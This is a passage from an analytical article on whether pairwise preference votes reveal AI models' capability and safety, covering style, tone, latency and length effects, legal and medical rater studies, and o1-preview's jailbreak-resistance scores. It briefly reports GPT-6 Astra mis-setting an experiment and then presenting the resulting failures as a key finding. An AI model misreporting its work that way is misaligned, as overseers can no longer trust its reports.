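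| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Many users had asked why the small GPT-4o mini ranked above models that seemed more capable. The adjustment suggests that its long, heavily formatted answers were much of the reason. ChatGPT's GPT-4o, however, stayed first after the adjustment. If GPT-4o did benefit from work on its style, as Lambert thought, the benefit probably came from something this regression did not measure, such as tone.

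In April 2025 Arena added tone and emojis to the calculation and called the result sentiment control. A Gemini model sorted the answers into five tones from "very negative" to "very positive", ignoring the subject of the conversation. Once Arena adjusted for tone, emojis, length and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

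Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. They lost even to "very negative" answers, which got 54% of the votes. Arena suggests this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. A reasoning model that answers in a neutral, factual style could therefore lose votes even when its answer is correct.

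These tone figures are simple win rates that don't adjust for which model wrote each answer. Arena noted that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. If newer models are both warmer and more capable, some votes that appear to be for warmth were actually for better answers.

### Waiting time

Showdown's users tended to favour the answer that took longer to load, even after Scale adjusted for length and formatting. Scale suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it did not measure could explain the pattern.

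The adjustment for loading time lowered the rank of every Claude model with extended reasoning, Anthropic's option for having a model reason before it answers:

| Claude model | No adjustment | Loading time only | All adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Opus 4.1, extended reasoning | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Opus 4, extended reasoning | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
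| Sonnet 4, extended reasoning | 7 | 8 | 8 |

In the fully adjusted scores, each Claude model without extended reasoning scored 26 to 42 points higher than the same model with it, which predicts a win rate of 54% to 56% in head-to-head comparisons. The versions with extended reasoning won head-to-head on harder prompts, but Showdown had too few of those prompts to raise their overall rank.

Adjusting for loading time may be unfair to reasoning models, because the reasoning causes the wait. These models usually reason longer on harder prompts, where reasoning also helps most. Suppose Claude takes 30 seconds to answer a difficult tax question and wins because its answer is right. The regression may attribute the win to the delay. Loading time also increases with length, since a long answer takes longer to write.

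An experiment can separate the effect of waiting from the effect of reasoning. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 Americans do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. Their software held back each answer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the request and then displayed it at a fixed speed. Everyone used the same model, and the delay gave it no extra time to reason.

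Participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness rose from 6.19 after 2 seconds to 6.44 after 9. Delay had no clear effect on the other five ratings, including clarity and trust. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 described it as the AI thinking or processing, and 63 felt it made little difference.

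The effect on thoughtfulness would narrowly remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven ratings, but the effect on usefulness would not. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% over the target. These exclusions were probably most common in the 2-second group, where the margin was only 0.4 seconds, so the final groups may not have been perfectly comparable. More importantly, each participant experienced only one delay, whereas a rater in a pairwise test can read the fast answer while waiting for the slow one.

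In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), where participants could compare speeds, most said they would use the fastest conversational agent and rejected the slowest. Termignon and colleagues also suspect that slow answers lose votes on compar:IA, but they offer no measurements. A pause probably feels more awkward in a conversation with a virtual character than in a request for help with a memo. Neither source shows how people would react to waiting several minutes for an answer, as some reasoning models require.

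### When the adjustment removes quality

Length can be a side effect of quality. For example, LMSYS notes that an answer explaining its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better. If the explanation wins votes, the regression attributes some of those votes to length and lowers the model's adjusted score. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning medical answers were longer than losing ones, but interprets this as a bias towards wordiness.

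Changing a model's instructions gives some idea of how much length alone can do. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They asked GPT-4 Turbo itself for either as much detail as possible or as little as the question needed, and compared the results with its usual answers:

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Original win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
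|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The model's abilities were the same throughout, so the original win rates were a poor measure of them. Adjusting for length removed nearly all the benefit of extra detail but left the concise answers eight points behind, perhaps because they omitted something useful or because the adjustment was too small. The judge was a language model, and people might react less strongly to length.

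Adjusting for length can also create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues point out that a developer could shorten a model's answers on questions it handles badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length instead of quality. They reduced this risk by limiting how much of a model's performance the regression could attribute to length.

Neither Arena's original style control nor its sentiment control adjusted for how varied an answer's vocabulary was. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a more varied vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a stronger association than for length or bold text in the same calculation. Adding vocabulary to the controls would not fully separate style from content, because varied words can be a matter of style or can come from a more specific and informative answer.

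A single coefficient can also hide differences between tasks. In the French votes, code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding prompts and 6% lower odds on writing prompts, although the researchers sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules they had not validated. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it stopped using style control by default in its search ranking.

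Zilinskas and colleagues found that style control did not make rankings agree better with seven benchmarks that have correct answers. Better agreement would be expected if style control removed mostly bias. The rankings' correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks, but each difference was small enough to be chance.

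This is a weak test, because only 10 to 38 models had scores on both sides and some of the models whose rank changed most under style control were missing. On compar:IA's public ranking in July 2026, switching on style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The Epoch comparison included neither model, so it can't show whether those changes made the ranking more accurate, though they would look that way to someone who already believed GPT-5.3 was the better model.

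### Adjusted and raw scores answer different questions

Defenders of style control can reply that it was never meant to measure a model's true quality. A raw score estimates which model people would choose based on the answers as written, while an adjusted score estimates which they would choose if the answers had the same length and formatting. Both can be correct even when they rank the models differently.

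Whether to use the raw or the adjusted score depends on the decision. The raw score suits a company choosing a chatbot for its staff to use without customization, because staff will read answers in the model's usual length and layout. The adjusted score is more relevant to a developer who plans to specify a 100-word limit and plain text. Neither score is enough to determine which model gives correct legal advice.

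This is a good reason to publish both scores, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't make the adjusted score a reliable prediction of how raters would judge shorter answers. The regression uses other comparisons to estimate how they would vote if the lengths were equal, without shortening any answers. A model told to write less might leave out its best point or its worst digression. The developer with the 100-word limit would learn more from a small test with that limit in place.

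Adjusting for loading time is harder to defend. Reasoning models need time to reason, so a comparison at equal speed assumes a product that nobody can currently use. The adjustment still makes sense for someone who wants to judge only the answers, or who will run the model overnight.

### Removing differences before the vote

A tester can avoid some of these statistical problems by making the answers more alike before anyone votes. The tester can also place the answers on the left and right at random, and show each pair in both orders to different raters to measure any bias towards one side.

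Matching length is harder. The tester can set both models a target length, as in the short-story study, but a limit may ruin some kinds of answer, such as proofs, and one model may keep to it better than the other. The tester can instead generate several answers from each model and choose the pair closest in length. This avoids the need for a length instruction, but it may select answers that are unusual for one of the models.

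To equalise formatting, the tester can tell both models to use Markdown and display their answers in the same way, which would have helped o3 in Showdown. Removing all formatting is stricter but makes code and tables hard to read. Another model could rewrite both answers in one layout, as long as someone checks that it has not corrected or dropped anything. Tone is the hardest feature to equalise, because rewriting a warm answer in a neutral voice changes what it tells the reader.

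Testers could also measure the effect of formatting by experiment. They could show half the raters an answer with bold text and the other half the same words without it, both against the same rival. Any difference in the win rate beyond chance would be due to the bold text. LMSYS announced plans to run randomised trials of this kind in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them in September 2026.

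A tester can equalise delay by holding back both answers until the slower one is ready and then displaying them at the same speed, as Tan and colleagues' software did with a single model. Raters then can't reward or punish a model for its speed, or recognise a reasoning model by its pause. But their votes also won't reflect the wait that real users would face, so the tester should report waiting times next to the win rate. Repeating the test with natural delays would show how many votes the wait gains or loses.

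## Whether preference shows which model is more capable

A rater can still vote for the wrong answer when a tester has matched the two answers for length, layout and delay. On a prompt with a correct answer, a vote is evidence of capability only if the rater notices which answer is correct.

### A model of one vote

Suppose a reasoning model A and a chat model B answer the same mathematics problem. If exactly one answer is right, the rater spots the difference with probability *d* and votes for the right one. In all other cases the rater goes by style, and A wins with probability *s*. These cases include differences the rater missed, and problems that both models got right or both got wrong. A's win rate is then

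W = *d* × P(only A is right) + *s* × (1 − *d* × P(exactly one is right))

The first term is the share of votes that A wins by being right, and the bracketed expression is the share that style decides.

The inputs can be the AIME contest scores that OpenAI published with o1-preview, which were 44.6% for o1-preview and 9.3% for GPT-4o. If the two models' successes are independent, o1-preview alone solves 40.45% of problems (0.446 × 0.907) and GPT-4o alone solves 5.15% (0.093 × 0.554). Exactly one model is therefore right on 45.60% of problems, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 54.40%. With perfect detection and no style effect (*d* = 1 and *s* = 0.5), W is 0.4045 + 0.5 × 0.5440, or about 68%.

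The same calculation works for other benchmarks in OpenAI's announcement. MATH has competition problems, GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, and MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects. The win rates below are illustrative because the values of *d* and *s* are invented and OpenAI did not report votes on these questions.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | W if *d* = 1, *s* = 0.5 | W if *d* = 0.5, *s* = 0.5 | W if *d* = 0.5, *s* = 0.4 |
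|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 68% | 59% | 51% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 61% | 56% | 48% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 52% | 51% | 42% |

o1-preview solved nearly five times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, yet even perfect raters would give it only 68% of the votes. Both models fail on half the problems, and there the raters might as well toss a coin. When style has no effect, the formula reduces to 50% plus *d* times half the difference in accuracy. With *d* = 1, this is the arithmetic that could connect o3-mini's 56% win rate with its 39% fewer major errors.

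In the last column, raters miss half of the differences in correctness and slightly prefer GPT-4o's style. o1-preview then barely wins on AIME and loses on the other three benchmarks, although it is more accurate on all four. Even if raters caught every error, o1-preview would get only 44% of the votes on MMLU with *s* = 0.4, because both models answer most of the questions correctly. Votes on a fixed set of prompts therefore become a worse guide to accuracy as the models improve.

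The independence assumption is certainly false, since a problem that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. But replacing it with the opposite extreme, where GPT-4o solves only problems that o1-preview also solves, changes no win rate in the table by more than 1.5 percentage points.

A more serious difficulty is that a single win rate doesn't determine both *d* and *s*. A 59% win rate for A could come from raters who spot half the differences and are indifferent to style, or from raters who spot none and prefer A's style 59% of the time. A tester with an answer key can separate the two by looking at the problems that only one model solved. If A wins 70% of the votes when only A is right and 20% when only B is right, the difference gives *d* = 50%, because style affects both figures equally, and *s* is then 40%. This assumes that raters catch both models' errors equally often,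 which may be untrue if training has made one model's wrong answers more convincing.

### Legal work at three levels of quality

Most professional work has no answer key. Even the outcome of a court case is a poor check on a lawyer's vote, because a good brief can lose when the facts are bad. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by building differences in quality into the answers before anyone judged them. Its results are the strongest evidence so far for trusting preferences.

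The researchers took 30 tasks from a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour or writing counter-arguments to a summary judgment brief. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers for each task at each of three levels, with instructions to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience found the variation realistic. The differences between levels were fairly subtle, since GPT-5.4, acting as an LLM judge, preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels only about two thirds of the time.

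The raters were 51 practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney either scored three answers one by one against a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs. Each attorney alternated between the two methods from task to task.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Comparisons won by the intended better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
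| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that a method put the three levels in the intended order on every task, and random ordering would average 0. Pairwise comparison almost always recovered the intended order, while rubrics did little better than random ordering.

The second row is less favorable to pairwise comparison, because individual attorneys chose against the intended order in a third of their comparisons. The rank correlation is so high because it pools about 17 votes for each pair of levels on each task. If each vote has an independent 67% chance of being right, the majority of 17 votes is right about 93% of the time. But pooling helps only if the errors are mostly random. If most attorneys share a mistaken preference, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

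Pooling did not help the rubrics, probably because they checked for points that Claude included at every level, while the instructions mainly changed how deeply it analysed them. On any single criterion, answers from different levels received the same score about three quarters of the time. Removing the penalties for errors and irrelevant material made little difference to the attorneys' rankings. Yang and colleagues accept that other rubrics might have done better. They also found that, in individual judgments, pairwise comparison had the smallest advantage among the most senior attorneys.

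GPT-5.4, used as an LLM judge, also recovered the intended order better from pairwise comparisons than from rubrics, and so did the seven other models tested, when measured by individual judgments. But the average correlation between GPT-5.4's ordering and the attorneys' was only 0.375 for pairwise comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics.

### Reversing the lengths

The intended better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. An "excellent" answer was typically about twice as long as an "intermediate" one. A rater with no legal knowledge could have scored far above the attorneys' 66.9% by always choosing the longer answer.

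The attorneys chose the shorter answer in about a third of comparisons, so they clearly did not follow such a rule. Their preference for the longer answer also did not grow steadily with the difference in length. They favoured the intended better answer in 64.0% of the pairs closest in length and 65.7% of the pairs furthest apart. But some of them may have treated length as a sign of thoroughness. In half the comparisons, the longer answer had at least 595 more words. Reading those extra words at 250 words a minute would take more than two minutes, longer than the median time for the whole comparison. Each answer appeared in two comparisons and an attorney needed to read it only once, but many must have skimmed.

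To investigate, Yang and colleagues invited attorneys back to judge pairs they had already seen, but with a new version of the weaker answer, written by Claude. The new version was longer than the unchanged "excellent" answer by as many words as the original had been shorter. For example, if the "excellent" answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 900, the new version would have about 2,100. Twelve attorneys made 300 of these comparisons.

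| Excellent answer against | Comparisons | Win rate when longer | Win rate when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Good answer | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both combined | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Overall, preference fell by 26.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1. To estimate how much of the original advantage was associated with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the comparison changes. Their estimate for answers of equal length is therefore 57.0%, halfway between 70.3% and 43.7%. On that estimate, 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above an even split, or about 66%, were associated with length, and 7.0 points remained.

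The detection model also fits these figures if "right" means "better as intended". One answer in each pair is always better, so the excellent answer's win rate is *d* + *s*(1 − *d*) when it is the longer one. When it is the shorter one, 1 − *s* replaces *s*. The two observed win rates then imply that attorneys spotted the intended difference in 14% of pairs (*d*) and otherwise chose the longer answer about 65% of the time (*s*). The interval for the remaining advantage runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so *d* could be between about 1% and 26%.

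The reversal shows that the attorneys were responding to more than the quality level named in Claude's instructions, because the excellent answers had not changed, yet they went from winning most of their comparisons to losing more than half. It doesn't show whether the attorneys were mistaken. Claude may have filled the extra space in its longer "intermediate" answers with useful analysis, in which case some of the new answers really were better and their labels were wrong. Yang and colleagues make the same point and decline to call the effect a length bias.

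Editing the answers by hand would give a clearer result. A lawyer could shorten the excellent answers without removing any legal point, or lengthen the weaker ones with repetition, and a second lawyer could confirm that the substance had not changed. If raters still preferred the longer answers, that would be evidence of a bias towards length.

### Answers with deliberate faults

Researchers can also know which of two answers is better by damaging one of them. Wu and Aji (2025) did this in *Style Over Substance* with an earlier generation of language models. They had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers containing deliberate faults. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

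This bears more directly on accuracy than the legal study, because a planted factual error is wrong whatever the raters think of it. But the ranking of faults depends on how bad each one was. A wrong date in a full biography may do less harm than a biography of only one line, so a rater may reasonably penalise the one-line biography more heavily.

Raters may have been lenient because they missed the errors or because they noticed them and did not care much. As a remedy, Wu and Aji replaced the single verdict with separate ratings for several qualities, including factual accuracy. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, particularly on accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'. A separate question about accuracy should have brought out any errors the crowdworkers had noticed but given little weight, so they probably missed them. In the detection model,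 this means their *d* was low, and new instructions can do little to raise it when a rater lacks the knowledge or time to check.

### AI work against a professional's

The graders in OpenAI's GDPval had far better conditions, with over an hour for each comparison in their own occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues had them compare each model's work on 220 tasks with a human professional's work, not with another model's. The professionals needed almost seven hours per task on average. Each model did every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model.

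| Model | Judged better than the professional's work |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% |
| o3 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% |

All three reasoning models did much better than GPT-4o. Because every model faced the same opponent, the Bradley-Terry formula can roughly estimate how they would do against each other. Counting ties as losses, o3 would beat GPT-4o about 79% of the time and GPT-5 would beat it about 82% of the time. In the short-story test, GPT-5 won only 60% to 63% of its votes against GPT-4o. GDPval's tasks are longer and more technical, so a stronger model has more chances to do better, and the graders had the training to notice.

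Part of the improvement may come from other differences between newer and older models. But Patwardhan and colleagues also ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and both did better when they reasoned more. On Scale's Showdown, where most prompts were everyday ones, GPT-5's rank instead fell as its reasoning effort rose.

A model's win rate against a person can also help estimate whether using the model saves time. Suppose a professional lets a model attempt a task, spends 109 minutes checking the result (the average in GDPval), and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't better than their own work would be. Doing the task by hand takes 404 minutes, so the attempt saves time only if the model's win rate is above 109 / 404, or about 27%. GPT-4o's win rate is well below this, so using it would slow the professional down. o4-mini's is just above it, and GPT-5 would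 make the work about 12% faster. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this calculation doesn't account for the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

Even these experts rewarded more than accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result, with 47.6% of its work judged as good as the professional's or better, and it did especially well on layout and appearance. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares before it was given a detailed instruction to check its files for such errors. That instruction raised its win rate by five percentage points. The graders had good reason to care about these errors, since a client would be right to complain about them. But the overall win rate does not show which model is better at accounting.

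The comparison was also not perfectly blind, because the researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the writing. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognised AI work might have judged it more harshly, or more generously, than work by a fellow professional.

The graders' 71% agreement also limits what one verdict can show. When other experts re-examined a sample of the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of ratings. Almost half of the ratings called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and about 29% called it bad or catastrophic (roughly 3% catastrophic). A win rate does not measure how bad a loss was, so a slightly dull report counts the same as a dangerously wrong diagnosis.

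### Judging against a fixed standard

Every comparison described so far produces a winner, even if the two answers are both unusable contracts or both excellent ones. An absolute standard avoids this because both answers can meet it or both can fail it.

The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is partly a comparison and partly an absolute standard. Human judges compare AI work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with a paid professional's work. They decide whether the AI's version is at least as good and whether a paying client would accept it. The best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These rates are far below GDPval's, although both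 tests use a professional's work as the benchmark, probably mainly because many of the index's projects require video, audio or three-dimensional design.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and judged them by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met it, including the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A preference test between those two could have shown which one raters preferred, but not that both fell short of the standard.

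Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the standard worked in an October round with slightly older models. Six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background information a new employee would get. Graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee's work, and only a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

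Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% in that round. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. Someone at Epoch would have had to correct or reject every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A rater comparing two such reports for clarity and interest might well have voted for this one, because finding the mistake required checking how the experiment was set up.

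Epoch's scores have their own weaknesses. Eleven tasks from one small research organisation are a narrow sample of office work, and other employers might accept work that Epoch rejects. Hong and colleagues also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Removing a task once a model can do it keeps the test difficult but lowers the average score.

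Epoch's criteria seem useful and the legal rubrics did not, but they were used for different purposes. A rubric should give equal scores to two memos that both contain every point a client needs. Equal scores are right for a client who wants to know whether either memo is adequate, but they don't help one who wants the better of the two. A rubric also records which points were missing. Pairwise votes are good for detecting small differences in quality, including some that experts find hard to put into words, but they don't show whether the better memo is good enough. A tester can collect both rubric scores and pairwise votes, as Yang and colleagues did, and also ask each rater whether they would use either answer as it stands.

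### Mathematics without votes

In parts of mathematics, correct answers can be identified without a vote. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program can compare them with a key. Checking a proof used to require an expert reader, but a model can now write one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, Linford (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

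The computer checks only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the original problem. For OpenAI's proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, a group of physicists appointed by the company examined and affirmed the Lean version. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, noted that the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. The physicists had to decide whether the formalization was faithful, which is a question of fact, not a preference between two proofs.

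Preference still matters when both proofs are correct. A student may learn much more from a one-page argument that explains its main idea than from thousands of lines of Lean. A pairwise test with student raters is a reasonable way to determine which of two explanations students find clearer.

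## Whether preference shows which model is safer

Votes can track capability well and still not show a difference in safety. "Safe" can mean that a model refuses harmful requests, such as one for help planning an attack. It can also mean that the model's ordinary advice contains no harmful errors, such as a wrong drug dose, or that the model behaves well when it has reason to think nobody is checking.

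A rater who reads two answers can easily detect a refusal if the test includes harmful requests. Only a rater who knows the right drug dose will notice a wrong one, and a missing warning is even harder to spot. Raters can learn almost nothing from two answers about how a model behaves unobserved, because that depends on what it does in other situations.

### How OpenAI scored o1-preview's safety

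When OpenAI announced o1-preview, it reported the preference votes in one section and these safety scores in another:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to standard harmful prompts | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Safe answers to challenging harmful prompts | 0.714 | 0.934 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | 0.770 | 0.960 |
| Resistance to the strongest jailbreaks in StrongREJECT, an academic test | 0.220 | 0.840 |
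| Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful | 0.924 | 0.976 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The share of unsafe answers to the challenging prompts fell from 28.6% to 6.6%. The largest change was in exploitative sexual content, where the share of safe answers rose from 48.3% to 94.9%.

According to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), these scores came from an automatic grader rather than from votes. For harmful prompts, the grader checked whether each answer contained anything unsafe under OpenAI's policy. For harmless prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", it checked whether the model had complied with the request. Unlike a win rate, the scores do not depend on a comparison with another model. But they measure how well answers follow OpenAI's own rules, and someone with a different idea of what a chatbot should refuse could reasonably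 score the same answers differently.

Either model could have won a preference test on the challenging prompts, depending on whether raters preferred safe answers. If the two models' successes are independent, only o1-preview gives a safe answer on 26.7% of the prompts (0.934 × 0.286), and only GPT-4o does on 4.7% (0.066 × 0.714). If raters choose at random when both answers are safe or both are unsafe, o1-preview would get 61% of the votes from raters who always prefer the safe answer and 39% from raters who always prefer the unsafe one because it gives them what they asked for.

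Arena's visitors seem to lean towards the second group. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of their comparisons and found that refusals on ethical grounds won significantly less often than ordinary answers, and also less often than refusals on technical grounds. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

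A cautious model can avoid much of this penalty by refusing more tactfully. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and answers. Answers that gave general information without actionable details drew less than half as many negative perceptions as flat refusals, and the user's motive made almost no difference. If two models both withhold the dangerous details, a vote between them may mostly measure how politely they withheld them.

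### Harmful errors in ordinary advice

Lay raters often see no difference in safety between two models. When Petrova and colleagues asked HUMAINE's participants which model was better on "trust, ethics and safety", 65% of the responses were ties, compared with 10% for the overall winner. The researchers mention that the models may have been about equally safe, or that the conversations may have given them little chance to be unsafe. We can't tell from the ties which explanation is right. Participants chose their own topics, and conversations about subjects such as sport or cooking rarely raise safety issues.

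Medicine offers better evidence, because specialists can specify what a safe answer should contain. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for *First, do NOHARM* from 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how far the benefit outweighed the harm. Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions.

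A pairwise test can expose an omission only if one of the answers includes the missing step, and even seeing the step may not be enough. When the same researchers asked 101 generalist physicians to write treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4, the physicians often left out valuable recommendations that the model had given them.

Reasoning models may also make their remaining errors harder to catch. External testers told OpenAI that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because its answers were more detailed. It also hallucinated less on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, at a rate of 44% against 61% for GPT-4o. Raters may therefore have preferred o1-preview both because it made fewer errors and because its remaining errors were harder to notice, and the win rate would not show how much each contributed.

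### Clinicians' votes and their own safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer*, an August 2026 paper from the Swiss university EPFL, compares preference votes with safety ratings of the same answers. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 blind comparisons of answers to medical prompts. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations). The researchers counted any score of −1 or −2 as a failure.

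In 5,168 comparisons, the clinician who voted for an answer also rated both answers. Two rates, calculated for each criterion, compare the votes with the ratings. The contradiction rate is the share of votes that went to the lower-rated answer. The non-informativeness rate also includes votes where the two answers had equal ratings.

| Criterion | Contradiction rate | Non-informativeness rate | Votes for the higher-rated answer |
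|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 58.5% |

In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but their figures indicate that it may be a better proxy than they think. Most of the 46% of votes in which the chosen answer had no advantage in harmlessness were ties, which make up 42% of all votes. If both answers are harmless, there is no safer one to choose. In the 58% of votes where the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they had rated safer 93% of the time. For accuracy, the figure was 97%.

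This agreement is probably inflated, because clinicians, like the short-story readers, may rate their favourite higher on everything. The ratings also can't be used to find dangers that clinicians missed, because an omission they didn't notice wouldn't affect their ratings or votes.

The researchers also tested what best predicted the votes, using McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for predictions no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness together scored slightly higher, at 0.588. Signs of refusal or escalation scored only 0.0002, but few answers showed them, so they could not have decided many votes.

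All the features together scored 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate scores, so the feature groups largely predict the same votes. The safety ratings add about 0.14 to what the other features predict, and length, clarity and completeness add about 0.18 to what the safety ratings predict. The paper calls length, clarity and completeness the "surface signal", a poor name for completeness in medicine, where most severe errors are omissions. A clinician who picks the more complete answer may therefore be picking the safer one.

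### Twelve models and a correlation that does not reproduce

The paper's broader claim is about models rather than individual votes. Its main table lists each model's Bradley-Terry strength and the share of its ratings that were failures. Some models also had to interpret images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

| Model | Preference strength | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Failures on ECG images |
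|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | 37.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | 34.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
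| Llama 3.3 70B, Meditron version | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | 53.3% |

GPT-5's Bradley-Terry strength is 1.03 higher than GPT-4o's, so it should win about 74% (1 / (1 + e^−1.03)) of comparisons between them. But its harmlessness failure rate was only 1.2 percentage points lower. If the win rate measured safety, we would expect a much larger difference.

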